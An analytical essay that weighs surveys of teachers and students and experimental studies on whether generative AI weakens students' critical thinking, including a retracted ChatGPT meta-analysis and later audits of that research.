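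Teachers also tend to notice the worst uses of AI. A paper with invented references is easy to spot. But when a student writes her own draft, asks a chatbot for the strongest objection and spends an evening answering it, her teacher sees almost no sign of AI and may simply conclude that she is good at arguing. Two-thirds of the respondents thought they could recognize AI-generated content, but they seldom find out what they missed. They probably overestimate how much of students' AI use is careless copying, and a forecast based on that estimate will also give copying too much weight.

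Many respondents also have little experience with the tools. A quarter never used generative AI, so they are poorly placed to judge how quickly it is improving.

Students who entered college in 2025 were in middle school when the pandemic closed classrooms. If they argue less well than the class of 2015, AI is only one possible cause, and a teacher cannot separate the causes by reading their papers.

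Whether the forecast comes true also depends partly on what teachers do next. If a historian expects AI to ruin her students' reasoning and so has them write their essays in class, the harm may never appear in her course. Her prediction would then look wrong even though it was sensible when she made it.

Rainie told Elon News Network that the teachers were strikingly more negative than the administrators surveyed a year earlier. This difference doesn't show which group was the better judge. Teachers' closeness to students is a reason to trust their judgment, but administrators see more of the institution and less of the cheating, and the technology changed in the year between the surveys.

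### The same worry in 2012

We can judge a group's forecasts by looking at its earlier ones. Some of what schoolteachers said about search engines and phones in 2012 is very close to what college teachers said about AI in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Technology plays a good—and bad—role in teens' research habits* (2012), the press release for that year's survey, warned in its subtitle of teenagers' "over-reliance on search engines." Similarly, 87% of the schoolteachers thought technology was shortening attention spans, and 83% of the college teachers expected AI to do so.

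Some of the 2012 teachers also feared that students' capacity for critical thinking was shrinking. When rating their students, 71% chose "fair" or "poor" for recognizing bias in online content, and 78% did so for patience in looking for information that is hard to find. Most of these teachers taught advanced or honors classes, so they were describing some of the country's stronger students. But without similar ratings from 1992, it is impossible to tell whether technology had lowered students' skills or teachers have always given teenagers low marks for patience.

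The teachers' comments are mixed. Pew Research Center's *Teachers’ Concerns About Broader Impacts of Digital Technologies on Their Students* (2012) quotes one teacher with 25 years of experience who found that students could read deeply and think critically about hard texts as well as the teacher's own generation had. Another complained that students mostly took articles at face value. Two teachers had given their classes Nicholas Carr's essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" In one class, a slim majority of students thought technology might be undermining their focus. Students in the other thought Carr was underrating them.

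A better sample from the same year suggests that teachers outside Pew's lists also worried about attention. Common Sense Media's *Entertainment Media Diets of Children and Adolescents May Impact Learning* (2012) presented a nationally representative survey of 685 classroom teachers, 71% of whom thought entertainment media hurt students' attention spans. According to Everything-PR, a public relations news site, 42% thought it hurt critical thinking. That is less than half the 2025 figure. The rise may be real, since a chatbot takes over more of the reasoning than a television does. But the surveys differ in technology, student age, wording and sampling, so the size of the increase means little.

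The 2012 teachers' answers don't show whether they were right that technology was creating a distracted generation. Nobody had specified how distracted, by what measure or compared with whom, and the researchers didn't test any student's attention. A fair check would require giving the same test to similar students before and after phones and search engines spread. Even a clear drop in scores wouldn't show how much of it technology caused, because schools changed in other ways too.

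The 2025 forecast has the same defect, because "diminish critical thinking skills" doesn't specify a test, a date or an amount. Even if the earlier worry about search engines had proved baseless, that would be weak evidence against the present one, because a student with a search engine in 2012 still had to write the essay.

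## What other surveys of teachers and students find

Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 covered effects that people had already noticed, whereas the January 2026 survey mostly collected forecasts, and some of the others also had better samples. These surveys suggest that worry about critical thinking is common among students as well as teachers, but the share who are worried depends heavily on the question asked.

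### College teachers

The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, polls Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences every year. In its 2026 poll of more than 460 professors, nearly two-thirds said AI had had a "somewhat negative" or "very negative" effect on courses they had taught (Whitford, 2026, *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact*). A year earlier, 42% had said so.

Harvard is a single wealthy university, so the two-thirds figure is little evidence of what teachers elsewhere think. The increase is more informative, because if pessimistic professors are always more willing to reply, that inflates both years' figures and the difference between them is still meaningful. With samples of about this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than six or seven points. However, pessimistic professors may have become more willing to reply in 2026.

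*Nearly Half of Surveyed Faculty Pessimistic on AI Impact in Higher Ed*, by Hamid and Schisgall, reports that in the Crimson's 2023 survey, 47% of the professors who replied expected AI to have a negative impact on higher education and 21% expected a positive one. More professors now report harm in their own courses than predicted harm to higher education then. This gives the pessimists some support, but a "negative effect on courses" doesn't have to mean that students reason less well. A professor who had to replace take-home essays with oral exams could choose "somewhat negative" even if her students reason as well as ever.

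Nearly nine in ten of the Harvard professors had received work that they knew or believed came from AI, but only 64% felt somewhat or very confident that they could tell AI work from students' own. At least a fifth must therefore have received such work without much confidence that they could recognize it. Only 12% had referred a case to the honor council in the past year, so the council's records would not include most of the AI use that professors suspect.

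The news site Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research asked faculty about trust, emailing 100,296 of them between 21 September and 8 October 2026 and receiving 1,665 full or partial replies. Whitford (2026) reports in *Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* that professors said AI had eroded their confidence in the authenticity of students' work and damaged trust. These professors were also describing their experience, but of losing trust rather than of students thinking worse. A historian who no longer knows who wrote an essay has lost evidence about her student's reasoning, which may or may not have changed.

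Only about one in 60 of the people emailed replied. Inside Higher Ed gives a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, which is the standard formula's result for 1,665 people when opinion is evenly split. Like the January survey's margin, it does not cover differences in who chooses to reply. If half of the faculty on the list had lost trust in students' work, and they were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up three-quarters of the respondents.

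The survey's range of topics may have reduced this problem. Many questions were about politics, academic freedom and morale, so worry about AI was probably not the main reason people answered. But six in ten respondents said their enthusiasm for working in higher education had declined over the past two years, and people who are unhappy at work may also judge AI more harshly.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) published a report on 2 December 2026 that is mainly about working conditions. In April, its committee on technology ran a qualitative survey of more than 200 full- and part-time faculty, who described heavier workloads, worse learning outcomes and more surveillance on campus. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) notes that the committee acknowledges the sample does not represent all AAUP members. A survey like this is most useful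 for learning why people hold their views. Several respondents used AI to replace teaching assistants and graders they no longer had, and the committee's chair, Britt Paris of Rutgers University, called AI a "tool of austerity." Some of the hostility to AI is therefore about staffing, and a teacher who resents AI for that reason may find it easier to believe that it also harms students.

Faculty seemed more positive about AI in a larger survey by AAUP branches in the South, which received 2,763 responses from 13 states. *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (Boedy, 2026) reports "optimism about AI" alongside growing fears of government intrusion into the curriculum. The two results can both be right, since a teacher can be optimistic about AI for research or paperwork and still dislike its effect on essays.

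In February, the College Board (2026), which runs the SAT college entrance exam, published a survey of more than 3,000 faculty members. Asked about their experience, 74% reported that students were using AI to write essays. The College Board also described faculty concern about original writing and critical thinking as "near-universal." We can't infer from this how many teachers expect harm, because a teacher can be very concerned about a harm that she gives only a one-in-five chance of happening.

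### Teachers in other countries

At the University of British Columbia in Canada, 491 faculty members completed a survey between 17 February and 9 March 2026. It mostly covered current practice, such as how teachers explain what students may do with AI. UBC describes its faculty as "deeply divided." Some used AI to reduce their workload and find teaching ideas, while others saw it as a threat to the core mission of higher education.

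The Digital Education Council's 2026 survey collected 45,398 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries. According to Solutions Review, the share of faculty in the United States and Canada who intended to use AI in their teaching fell from 76% to 67% within a year, leaving it the lowest of any region. The share stayed about the same in Asia, Europe and Latin America.

Solutions Review explains the North American drop by pointing to the 90% figure in the January survey. That explanation is a guess, because the two surveys reached different people, and European teachers might be just as worried about critical thinking but use AI anyway. Still, the regional difference is a reason not to assume that teachers everywhere share American teachers' opinions. Students in Madrid and Michigan use much the same chatbots, so if teachers' attitudes came only from seeing how chatbots affect students,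 they would probably have moved in a similar direction in both places. Local conditions, such as how much of a grade depends on take-home work, presumably matter too.

### A random sample of schoolteachers

The best sample of teachers comes from a poll Ipsos conducted for the radio network NPR. *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (Ipsos, 2026) reports the answers of 545 American schoolteachers, surveyed between 27 April and 5 May 2026. Ipsos drew them from a panel it recruits by random sampling, so the poll's margin of error, 5 percentage points, is meaningful.

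Of these teachers, 54% said AI is making it harder for students to learn critical thinking skills. The true share probably lies between 49% and 59%, so a majority is likely but not certain. The statement is about the present, so teachers could answer from experience, though they may have relied on general impressions instead.

Several things could explain why 54% is so far below 90%. Many of the Ipsos teachers work in elementary schools, where pupils presumably use chatbots less. High school teachers were more likely than elementary teachers to call AI's overall impact on education negative (47% versus 32%). The harm that teachers expect may also not have happened yet. The share of college teachers who expected "a lot" of harm was 66%, which is much closer to the Ipsos figure. The better sampling could also explain part of the gap, but the other differences make it impossible to say how much.

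Ipsos also gave teachers a middle option when it asked about AI's overall impact on education so far. About half (49%) chose a mix of positive and negative, 40% chose negative and 9% chose positive.

Fifty-seven percent of the teachers also said AI is making it harder to assess how much students know. These teachers have weaker grounds for saying that students' critical thinking has suffered, yet at least 11% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, and the real overlap is probably much larger. The two views are most consistent for teachers who can still watch students work, and 39% of the sample had started to require more assignments in class.

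Most of these teachers would probably reject a comparison between worries about AI and the worries about search engines in 2012. Seventy-four percent thought AI had bigger implications for schools than past technological changes, and 10% thought it was no different.

### Students' views of AI and critical thinking

In December 2025, RAND, an American research organization, surveyed 1,214 students from middle school through college, drawn from its nationally representative American Youth Panel. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) presented the results the following March. The share of students who agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking was 67%, up from 54% in February 2025, according to a summary by the University of Virginia School of Data Science, *Students think AI hurts their thinking. They use it anyway*. The share who used AI for homework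 also rose, from 48% in May to 62% in December.

*Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that this worry grew fastest among middle school students, from 48% to 68% between February and December. Over the same period, it grew from 55% to 65% among high school students. Among college students, 70% were worried. The use of AI for homework also grew fastest in middle school, from 30% to 46% between May and December.

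The RAND question doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is about a general belief. Prothero describes the answers as students' concern about their own critical thinking. But according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, the statement was that increased AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking skills. A student could agree with that while thinking only of her classmates.

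CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of students who don't use AI believed it harms critical thinking, compared with 67% of all students. Since 62% of students used AI for homework, the share among users must have been around 60%. Some students presumably avoid AI because they think it is harmful, and some users may play down a harm that would reflect badly on them. Non-users cannot be basing their belief on what AI has done to their own thinking.

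Heather Schwartz of RAND told Prothero that "just thinking it harms your critical thinking" does not prove that it does. But she worries about students losing what she calls first-draft thinking, the struggle with a blank page or a math problem that has no steps yet. She argues that even a very good explanation from AI removes the moment when a student has to work out where to start. If she is right, some tutoring use could be harmful too, even for students who use AI only for explanations.

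*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 70% of students believed AI improved their understanding of course materials and 60% believed it improved their learning ability, but only 41% thought it improved their grades. Students who believed in these benefits were more likely to use AI. This doesn't contradict the RAND result, because a student may understand a lecture better after a chatbot explains it and still suspect that she questions the lecture less.

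In a survey of more than 8,000 higher-education students in several parts of the world, about a fifth of those who used AI said they found it harder to solve problems without it. 张 reports this result from a *Nature* feature but doesn't name the organization that ran the survey or the countries it covered, so the sample is hard to judge.

The answer could overstate or understate dependence on AI. Someone who misses a chatbot may only miss the convenience, as a driver misses satellite navigation on a route she could find without it. But a student who uses AI for everything may not realize that she can't solve problems alone, because she never tries.

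### What students say about themselves and about their peers

*Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), reports on a survey of three groups between June and September 2026: 1,201 Dartmouth College undergraduates, 332 students about to enter Dartmouth, and 1,003 students at four-year colleges around the country. The researchers asked about specific uses of AI, and students answered each question once about their peers and once about themselves. The national group came from a panel run by the survey company College Pulse and answered between 10 and 23 September (Dartmouth, 2026). The researchers weighted this group's answers to match the national student population.

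The table shows the national results, most of them as reported in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026). The last column is explained below.

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it | Number of peers that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% | 8 |
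| Get problem set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% | 6 |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% | 3 |
| Summarize readings | 39% | 60% | 2 |
| Create outlines for papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 2 |
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | 1 |

The gap is widest for the uses that involve the least thought, and there is no gap for the most respectable use. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon consider three explanations, each with a different implication for teachers' estimates of how students use AI.

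Students may be hiding their own cheating while reporting other people's. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think this is "undoubtedly" part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, students' reports about their peers would be more accurate, and teachers who believe that careless copying is common would be about right. Anonymous student surveys would then be a poor check on teachers' impressions, because students' reports about themselves would be too low.

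Students may instead overestimate how much their peers cheat. A classmate who pastes in a whole essay an hour before the deadline makes a better story than one who spends the evening on AI-generated practice quizzes. Teachers also notice the worst uses most easily, so if this explanation is right, they probably make the same mistake, and a forecast about "students" would apply only to a minority of them.

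Or students may have reported the worst behavior they had seen among many peers. Then nobody needs to be lying or mistaken. If a share *p* of students do something, and a student has *n* peers in mind, the chance that at least one of them does it is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 8% of students copy and paste, and peers behave independently of each other, the chance that at least one of eight peers does it is 49%, almost exactly the share who said their peers copy and paste. In a class of forty, the chance is 96%, so teachers might overestimate how common copying is.

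The last column of the table applies the same formula to every row, and the results count against this explanation. A student thinking of eight peers would almost certainly know one who uses AI to explain difficult concepts, so nearly everyone should have said that their peers do it, but only 58% did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon make the same objection without the arithmetic, saying that they cannot rule out worst-case reporting but that the two rates match well for other questions. Worst-case reporting could still play a part if bad behavior is more memorable.

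The matching rates don't show whether students were hiding their own behavior or overestimating their peers', because both would produce a gap mainly where the behavior is embarrassing. The order of the questions doesn't show which it was either. Students answered about their peers first, which may have made it easier to admit to something "everyone" does or encouraged them to set themselves apart.

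A survey could make it easier for students to admit copying and pasting by having each one privately flip a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell from a "yes" whether that student had copied and pasted. If 8% of students had, about 54% would answer "yes", and if half had, about 75% would.

Two universities have found similar gaps. In an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60% said they used AI tools and 90% believed that the average student did. The Hechinger Report suggests that students were underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. But both figures could be accurate, because if 60% of students use AI, the typical student does use it.

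In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 20% of students said they always or usually used AI, while 74% believed that their peers used it that often. Using AI often is not cheating in itself, so students had less reason to hide it than they would have to hide copying. A good part of the gap therefore probably comes from students overestimating how often their peers use AI.

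Teachers seem to be roughly right about how many students use AI at all. Three-quarters of the January respondents guessed that at least 60% of undergraduates at their institution used it for coursework, and 72% of college students told RAND that they used it for homework. It is less clear how many students delegate their work to AI, and the forecast depends heavily on that number. Suppose students who copy and paste lose 0.5 SD on a test of critical thinking and everyone else loses nothing. The average then falls by 0.04 SD if 8% of students copy and paste, which no teacher would notice, and by 0.25 SD if 50% do.

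Mistaken beliefs about peers could also make the problem worse, because a student who wrongly thinks that half her class pastes in essays written by AI has a reason to start doing so herself. In the national sample, 39% of students felt they had to use AI because their peers did, compared with 14% of the incoming Dartmouth students, who had not yet taken a college course there. In the national sample, 70% also said AI had made take-home work unfair.

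Students came closest to agreeing with their teachers about writing. Nationally, 84% said using AI for writing can hurt the development of writing skills, as did 92% at Dartmouth, the highest agreement on any question there. The paper's abstract gives the 92% figure for "students" without mentioning Dartmouth. But 52% of the national sample said that working back and forth with AI produces better results than either they or AI would achieve alone.

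Field of study may explain part of the remaining difference between teachers and students. At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said AI deepens understanding, compared with 48% in arts and humanities. Only 4% of the national student sample studied arts and humanities, while 37% of the January survey's teachers taught them. A survey of physics teachers and philosophy students might well have found the teachers more positive about AI than the students.

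### Where the groups agree

The general public is worried too. In September 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center released a survey of American adults about AI's effects on human connection, purpose, agency and critical thinking. In the survey, 69% expected AI to weaken human connection, though daily AI users described some personal satisfaction and useful results (Elon University, 2026).

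Teachers, students and other adults all tend to think that AI is bad for people's thinking or relationships, but they are less likely to report harm to themselves. The table compares the questions closest to critical thinking.

| Who answered | What they were judging | Type of question | Share who saw harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| College teachers (Watson and Rainie) | Students in the future | Forecast | 90% |
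| Students (Schwartz and Diliberti) | AI use for schoolwork in general | General belief | 67% |
| Schoolteachers (Ipsos) | Students now | Present effect | 54% |
| Students who use AI (张) | Their own problem-solving without AI | Own experience | About 20% |

The samples and wording differ, so the exact differences between the rows mean little. But the share is much lower when people describe themselves than when they describe others. Communication researchers have long observed a similar pattern, called the third-person effect, in which people tend to think advertising and propaganda affect others more than themselves. People may be too harsh about others, too kind to themselves, or both.

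Agreement between groups would be stronger evidence if each had reached its view independently. Teachers warn students about AI, students repeat the warning to pollsters, and journalists report both. 张 and Solutions Review each repeated the January survey's 90% figure, and some of their readers may since have answered surveys themselves. When non-users in RAND's survey agree that AI harms critical thinking, they must have got the idea from watching other people or hearing about it, so their answers add little evidence that it is true.

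Even if every teacher in the country correctly believed that AI weakened critical thinking, their agreement would not show whether the loss was 0.02 or 0.5 standard deviations. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) presents a nationally representative survey of how American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Such surveys can show that teenagers delegate work to AI, but not how much worse they think as a result.

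People answering a questionnaire also can't know how they would have reasoned without AI. The student who used a chatbot for her essay on Prohibition knows she struggled in the exam, but not whether she would have done better if she had written the essay herself.

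## Studies that try to measure critical thinking

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by giving people problems that have better and worse answers. Few studies of AI and critical thinking have done this. In most studies, people rated their own habits instead. A journal has also retracted one of the most widely shared papers reporting an improvement.

### Scored tests and self-ratings

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which both colleges and employers use, consists of short passages with multiple-choice questions about what follows from them. In one well-known practice item, a speaker says that the group needs to save time on a trip and should therefore fly. Test takers decide which of several assumptions the speaker is making. The speaker must be assuming that flying is faster than the alternatives, because the argument doesn't work otherwise. The speaker is not assuming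 that flying is more convenient than taking the train, even if that is true.

Diane Halpern, who holds that critical thinking is a general skill, built her test around everyday situations. People first respond in their own words and then choose from a list, which helps separate those who thought of a good answer from those who only recognized one. The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA) is closer to a college assignment. Students receive documents such as memos, news clippings and data tables, and write a recommendation based on them.

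Scored tests have their own problems. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions critics of another popular test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, who doubt that its formal-logic items measure the messier reasoning people need in real situations. Students also usually get no credit for these tests, so some don't try very hard.

Questionnaires are quicker and cheaper. People rate how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they usually check whether a source is credible. The answers measure dispositions more than skills, and Zahra and colleagues note that research has found only a moderate correlation between the two. Self-ratings can also be systematically wrong. A student who rarely questions what she reads may not notice this and rate herself highly, while a more careful student may give herself a lower rating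 because she remembers the times she didn't check.

### What students gained before chatbots

The best-known figure on critical thinking in college comes from *Academically Adrift* (2011), by the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa. They reported giving the CLA to 2,322 students at 24 four-year colleges as they started college in the fall of 2005, and again in the spring of 2007. The average gain was 0.18 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. Arum and Roksa found no statistically significant improvement for 45% of the students.

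Alexander Astin, a researcher on higher education at UCLA, objected that the 45% can't be taken as the share of students who learned nothing, though people often quote it that way, because a real gain can be too small to show up clearly on one student's test. Suppose every student truly improved by 0.18 SD, and luck and tiredness typically shifted each score by about 0.45 SD, which is realistic for a fairly reliable test. About 39% of the students would still score lower the second time.

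The small average gain is harder to dismiss because Ernest Pascarella and colleagues, who followed students at other colleges and used a multiple-choice test instead of the CLA, also found little growth in the first two years. Both research teams found gains of a bit less than half a standard deviation over four years.

In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 71 research reports, Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel estimated that students' critical thinking improves by 0.59 SD over four years of college. That would take an average first-year student to about the 72nd percentile of first-year students. Older studies tended to find larger gains than recent ones, so if students are learning less than they used to, the decline began before chatbots. Studies that follow only college students can't separate the effect of college from the effect of growing up.

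The 0.59 SD estimate gives a rough idea of how much harm AI could do by replacing practice. If AI stopped all growth in critical thinking during college, graduates would score about 0.6 SD lower than they otherwise would. A larger loss would mean students were also losing skills they had when they arrived. If AI removed a third of the growth, the loss would be 0.2 SD by graduation but only about 0.025 SD after one semester, which is too small for an ordinary one-semester study to detect.

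### The argument that colleges never taught it

In *We Have Never Taught Critical Thinking*, Soundar-Shah and Kestigian (2026) respond to the 90% figure by asking, if a new tool can erode critical thinking this quickly, "were we ever really teaching ..."

Soundar-Shah and Kestigian argue that most college teachers assign hard readings, demand evidence and hope that critical thinking develops as a by-product. They think methods such as structured dialogue and work on authentic problems teach critical thinking, but only when teachers deliberately build them into a course. Like Halpern, they think students need practice in transferring the skill from one subject to another. They accept that colleges have had some success, which they credit to the effort of researching, drafting and revising. Because AI now lets students avoid that effort outside class, the two want colleges to teach critical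 thinking directly.

Their opening question assumes that critical thinking is eroding quickly, which teachers have forecast but nobody has shown. Their main evidence that colleges were already failing is Arum and Roksa's 45% figure, which doesn't show that those students learned nothing. Huber and Kuncel's estimate suggests that the by-product method worked reasonably well, at least if college caused much of the gain.

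The evidence for teaching critical thinking explicitly is mixed. A 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues found that efforts to teach it raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. But Huber and Kuncel found that programs that tried to teach it across the whole curriculum, many of them in nursing, did not produce larger long-term gains than ordinary programs. Perhaps the early advantage fades, or other students catch up. Explicit teaching seems worth trying, but it is not a proven replacement for writing essays.

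Soundar-Shah and Kestigian are most convincing about friction, but their point is the familiar worry about lost practice, which gives teachers more reason to fear AI. Their title overstates the case, because AI would have little to undo if colleges had never taught critical thinking.

### Surveys that link AI use to weaker thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people of various ages and education levels and conducted 50 interviews. People who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, with a correlation of −0.68, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Heavy users also reported more cognitive offloading, and people who offloaded more had lower scores. Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, a news report on the study, attributes the weaker thinking largely to offloading,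 but a one-time survey cannot show that offloading caused it.

Participants reported their own AI use and cognitive offloading. For the critical thinking score, Gerlich drew on both Halpern's assessment and participants' descriptions of their own habits, so the score is partly self-reported.

Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It replaced a table that duplicated another, and Gerlich says the conclusions are unaffected. In the new table, education level accounts for about 86% of the variation in people's "deep thinking activities," which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.93. People who fill out the same questionnaire twice often don't match their own first answers that closely. A relationship this strong is very unusual in survey research, and the correction doesn't explain it. Until someone does, it is better not to rely heavily on the −0.68.

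In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed students. The researchers recruited instructors in science, technology, engineering and math, who passed the survey on to their classes between April and June 2025. They received 392 responses and kept 299, from five North American universities, after removing incomplete and careless ones. Students rated themselves on every measure, including critical thinking, which the researchers divided into openness to other views and skepticism about evidence. The students rated their thinking habits before answering questions about AI, which made thinking about AI less likely to affect those ratings.

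The table gives the main results. Each number is the predicted difference in a habit, in standard deviations, between students whose AI use differs by one standard deviation.

| Self-rated habit | Difference for one SD more AI use |
|---|---|
| Reflection (monitoring one's own understanding) | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) | −0.21 |

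Students who trusted AI more also used it more. The students who were keenest on technology, most comfortable with risk and most confident with computers were more prone to disengaging, which Choudhuri and colleagues had not expected. Previous experience with AI did not protect students from disengaging either. If these findings are right, teaching students to use the tools fluently may do little to keep them thinking.

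It is not clear how well the questionnaire separated these habits. Choudhuri and colleagues estimated how closely each pair of traits was related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (indistinguishable). The estimate for need for understanding and critical thinking was 0.07. Strangely, students who said they wanted to know why things work were hardly more likely than others to say that they questioned evidence. The estimate for reflection and trust in AI was much higher, at 0.84.

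Workers' self-reports fit a similar pattern. Zahra and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what AI produced. Someone could get better at checking and worse at producing, and a single score for critical thinking would not show either change.

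### Two students who fit the correlation

Suppose a chemistry student works 25 hours a week in a restaurant and gets home at eleven. Because of her job, she has a chatbot write most of her lab report and rarely stops to ask whether her results make sense. On a survey like the one by Choudhuri and colleagues, she would report heavy AI use and little reflection. Her job explains both answers, a problem researchers call confounding. Without the chatbot, she would sleep less but probably wouldn't reflect more.

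Her lab partner has plenty of time but has never cared why a procedure works, as long as it gives the right number, so a chatbot suits him well. He gives the same answers as she does, but his is a case of reverse causation, because a lack of curiosity led to his AI use.

A third student might have been curious until a year of delegating made her lazy, which is what the surveyed teachers fear. The survey can't distinguish these students because each answered it only once. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge this and say they report associations, not causation, although their subtitle refers to AI's "impacts" on students' habits. Their statistical model has an arrow from AI use to critical thinking, but they assumed its direction. In a model with only those two variables, reversing the arrow would leave the number at −0.41.

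Age is an obvious confounder in Gerlich's survey. James (2026), in *A 2025 study of over 600 people found a correlation between leaning*, reports that people aged 17 to 25 used AI most and scored lowest, while those 46 and older used it least and scored highest. Suppose that 20-year-olds average 60 points on a reasoning test and use AI daily, that 50-year-olds average 70 and use it once a month, and that AI has no effect on anyone's score. A researcher who pooled the two groups would still find that heavy users score lower. Comparing people of the same age would remove this problem, but not other confounders such as the restaurant job or the lack of curiosity.

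Self-ratings may also be lower among students who use AI a lot because those students have accepted the warning that AI weakens critical thinking. Students have heard this warning for years, and two-thirds of those RAND surveyed believed it.

If the self-ratings in these surveys are roughly right, the students who use AI most are also the ones who reflect least. A teacher who notices that her most AI-dependent students reason poorly may be seeing a real pattern, whatever its cause. Surveying the same students again after a year would let researchers check whether heavy AI use came before or after the drop in reflection.

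### Meta-analyses that report gains from ChatGPT

Several meta-analyses of classroom experiments seem to contradict the surveys. They report that ChatGPT improves "higher-order thinking," a broader term that covers critical thinking, problem-solving and creativity.

Few early studies measured critical thinking itself. Clearing House Unterricht's *Chatbots im Unterricht* (2024), a German summary for teachers, covers a 2023 meta-analysis in which only two studies had measured it. Their average gain was 0.69 SD, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.24 to 1.61, so it was unclear whether the effect was positive or negative.

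Two much larger meta-analyses appeared in 2025. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, by Deng and colleagues, covered 69 studies and reported better academic performance and an increase in "higher-order thinking propensities," which are inclinations rather than skills. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled 51 studies and reported gains of 0.87 SD in learning performance and 0.46 SD in higher-order thinking. One reason to doubt these numbers is that they would mean a few weeks with ChatGPT improves higher-order thinking nearly as much as four years of college improves critical thinking.

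The journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's messages about the retraction. The paper had already received almost 400,000 online visits in its first month.

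Deng and colleagues' paper has not been retracted, but it has many of the same problems. Of the 51 articles Wang and Fan used, 31 were also in Deng and colleagues' set, so neither paper independently supported the other. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher who criticized both papers before the retraction, told 404 Media that studies done within weeks of ChatGPT's release were unlikely to be good. He also found that Wang and Fan had copied the earlier paper's search terms, including the spelling mistakes.

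*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original studies. Some had not tested learning and only asked students about their motivation or how much they thought they had learned. In others, the ChatGPT group did not take an unaided test. In one translation study, for example, that group had ChatGPT translate the test passage, while the comparison group translated it by hand.

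The table summarizes the audit. It counts comparisons between a group that used ChatGPT and a group that didn't. It leaves out several unsuitable articles from Wang and Fan's set, which had included a duplicate, a retracted paper and another meta-analysis.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Measured learning directly | 48 | 36 |
| Measured it while the ChatGPT group was using ChatGPT | 7 | 8 |
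| Remaining direct measures of learning | 41 | 28 |
| ChatGPT group did significantly better on these | 27 | 18 |
| ChatGPT group did better, and the groups were clearly comparable | 1 | 2 |

Lawson and colleagues considered two groups comparable if they had similar kinds of teaching, equal practice with the type of test and equal time to learn. In a typical study that fails this standard, one group solves problems with ChatGPT's help and the other gets no help. If the first group learns more, that may be because it had help, and a textbook or a classmate might have worked just as well. In 19 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' studies, the two groups' teaching methods clearly differed, and 18 of those differences favored the ChatGPT group.

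For most of the other comparisons, the original researchers didn't describe what happened in enough detail to judge. Even the counts of 41 and 28 remaining direct measures may be too high, since *The Wrong Test* found that most of the studies behind one such estimate didn't report whether students could use ChatGPT during the test.

Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already checked some of Deng and colleagues' studies. They found that only a small minority described the treatment, used a meaningful comparison group and measured learning validly. Weidlich also worked on the later audit, so the two critiques are not fully independent. Deng and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they acknowledged weak baseline controls and simplistic measures of learning in their paper.

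The published average also comes out too high because researchers who find that ChatGPT made no difference are less likely to write up the result, and journals are less likely to accept it. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzes Wang and Fan's data with a correction for this bias. After the correction, the gains shrank greatly and the evidence for them disappeared, including for higher-order thinking.

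František Bartoš and colleagues made the same kind of correction on a much larger scale. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pools 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, some of them on older kinds of AI. The corrected average was 0.20 SD, about a third of the uncorrected one, and could plausibly be as low as zero. The results varied so much that a new study could easily find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD. An average across such different uses of AI doesn't help a teacher much in deciding about one of them.

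Newer meta-analyses still report moderate or large gains in higher-order thinking, but they may share these faults. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of a sample of such papers. He found that none included an adequate check for publication bias or a coherent definition of what was being measured.

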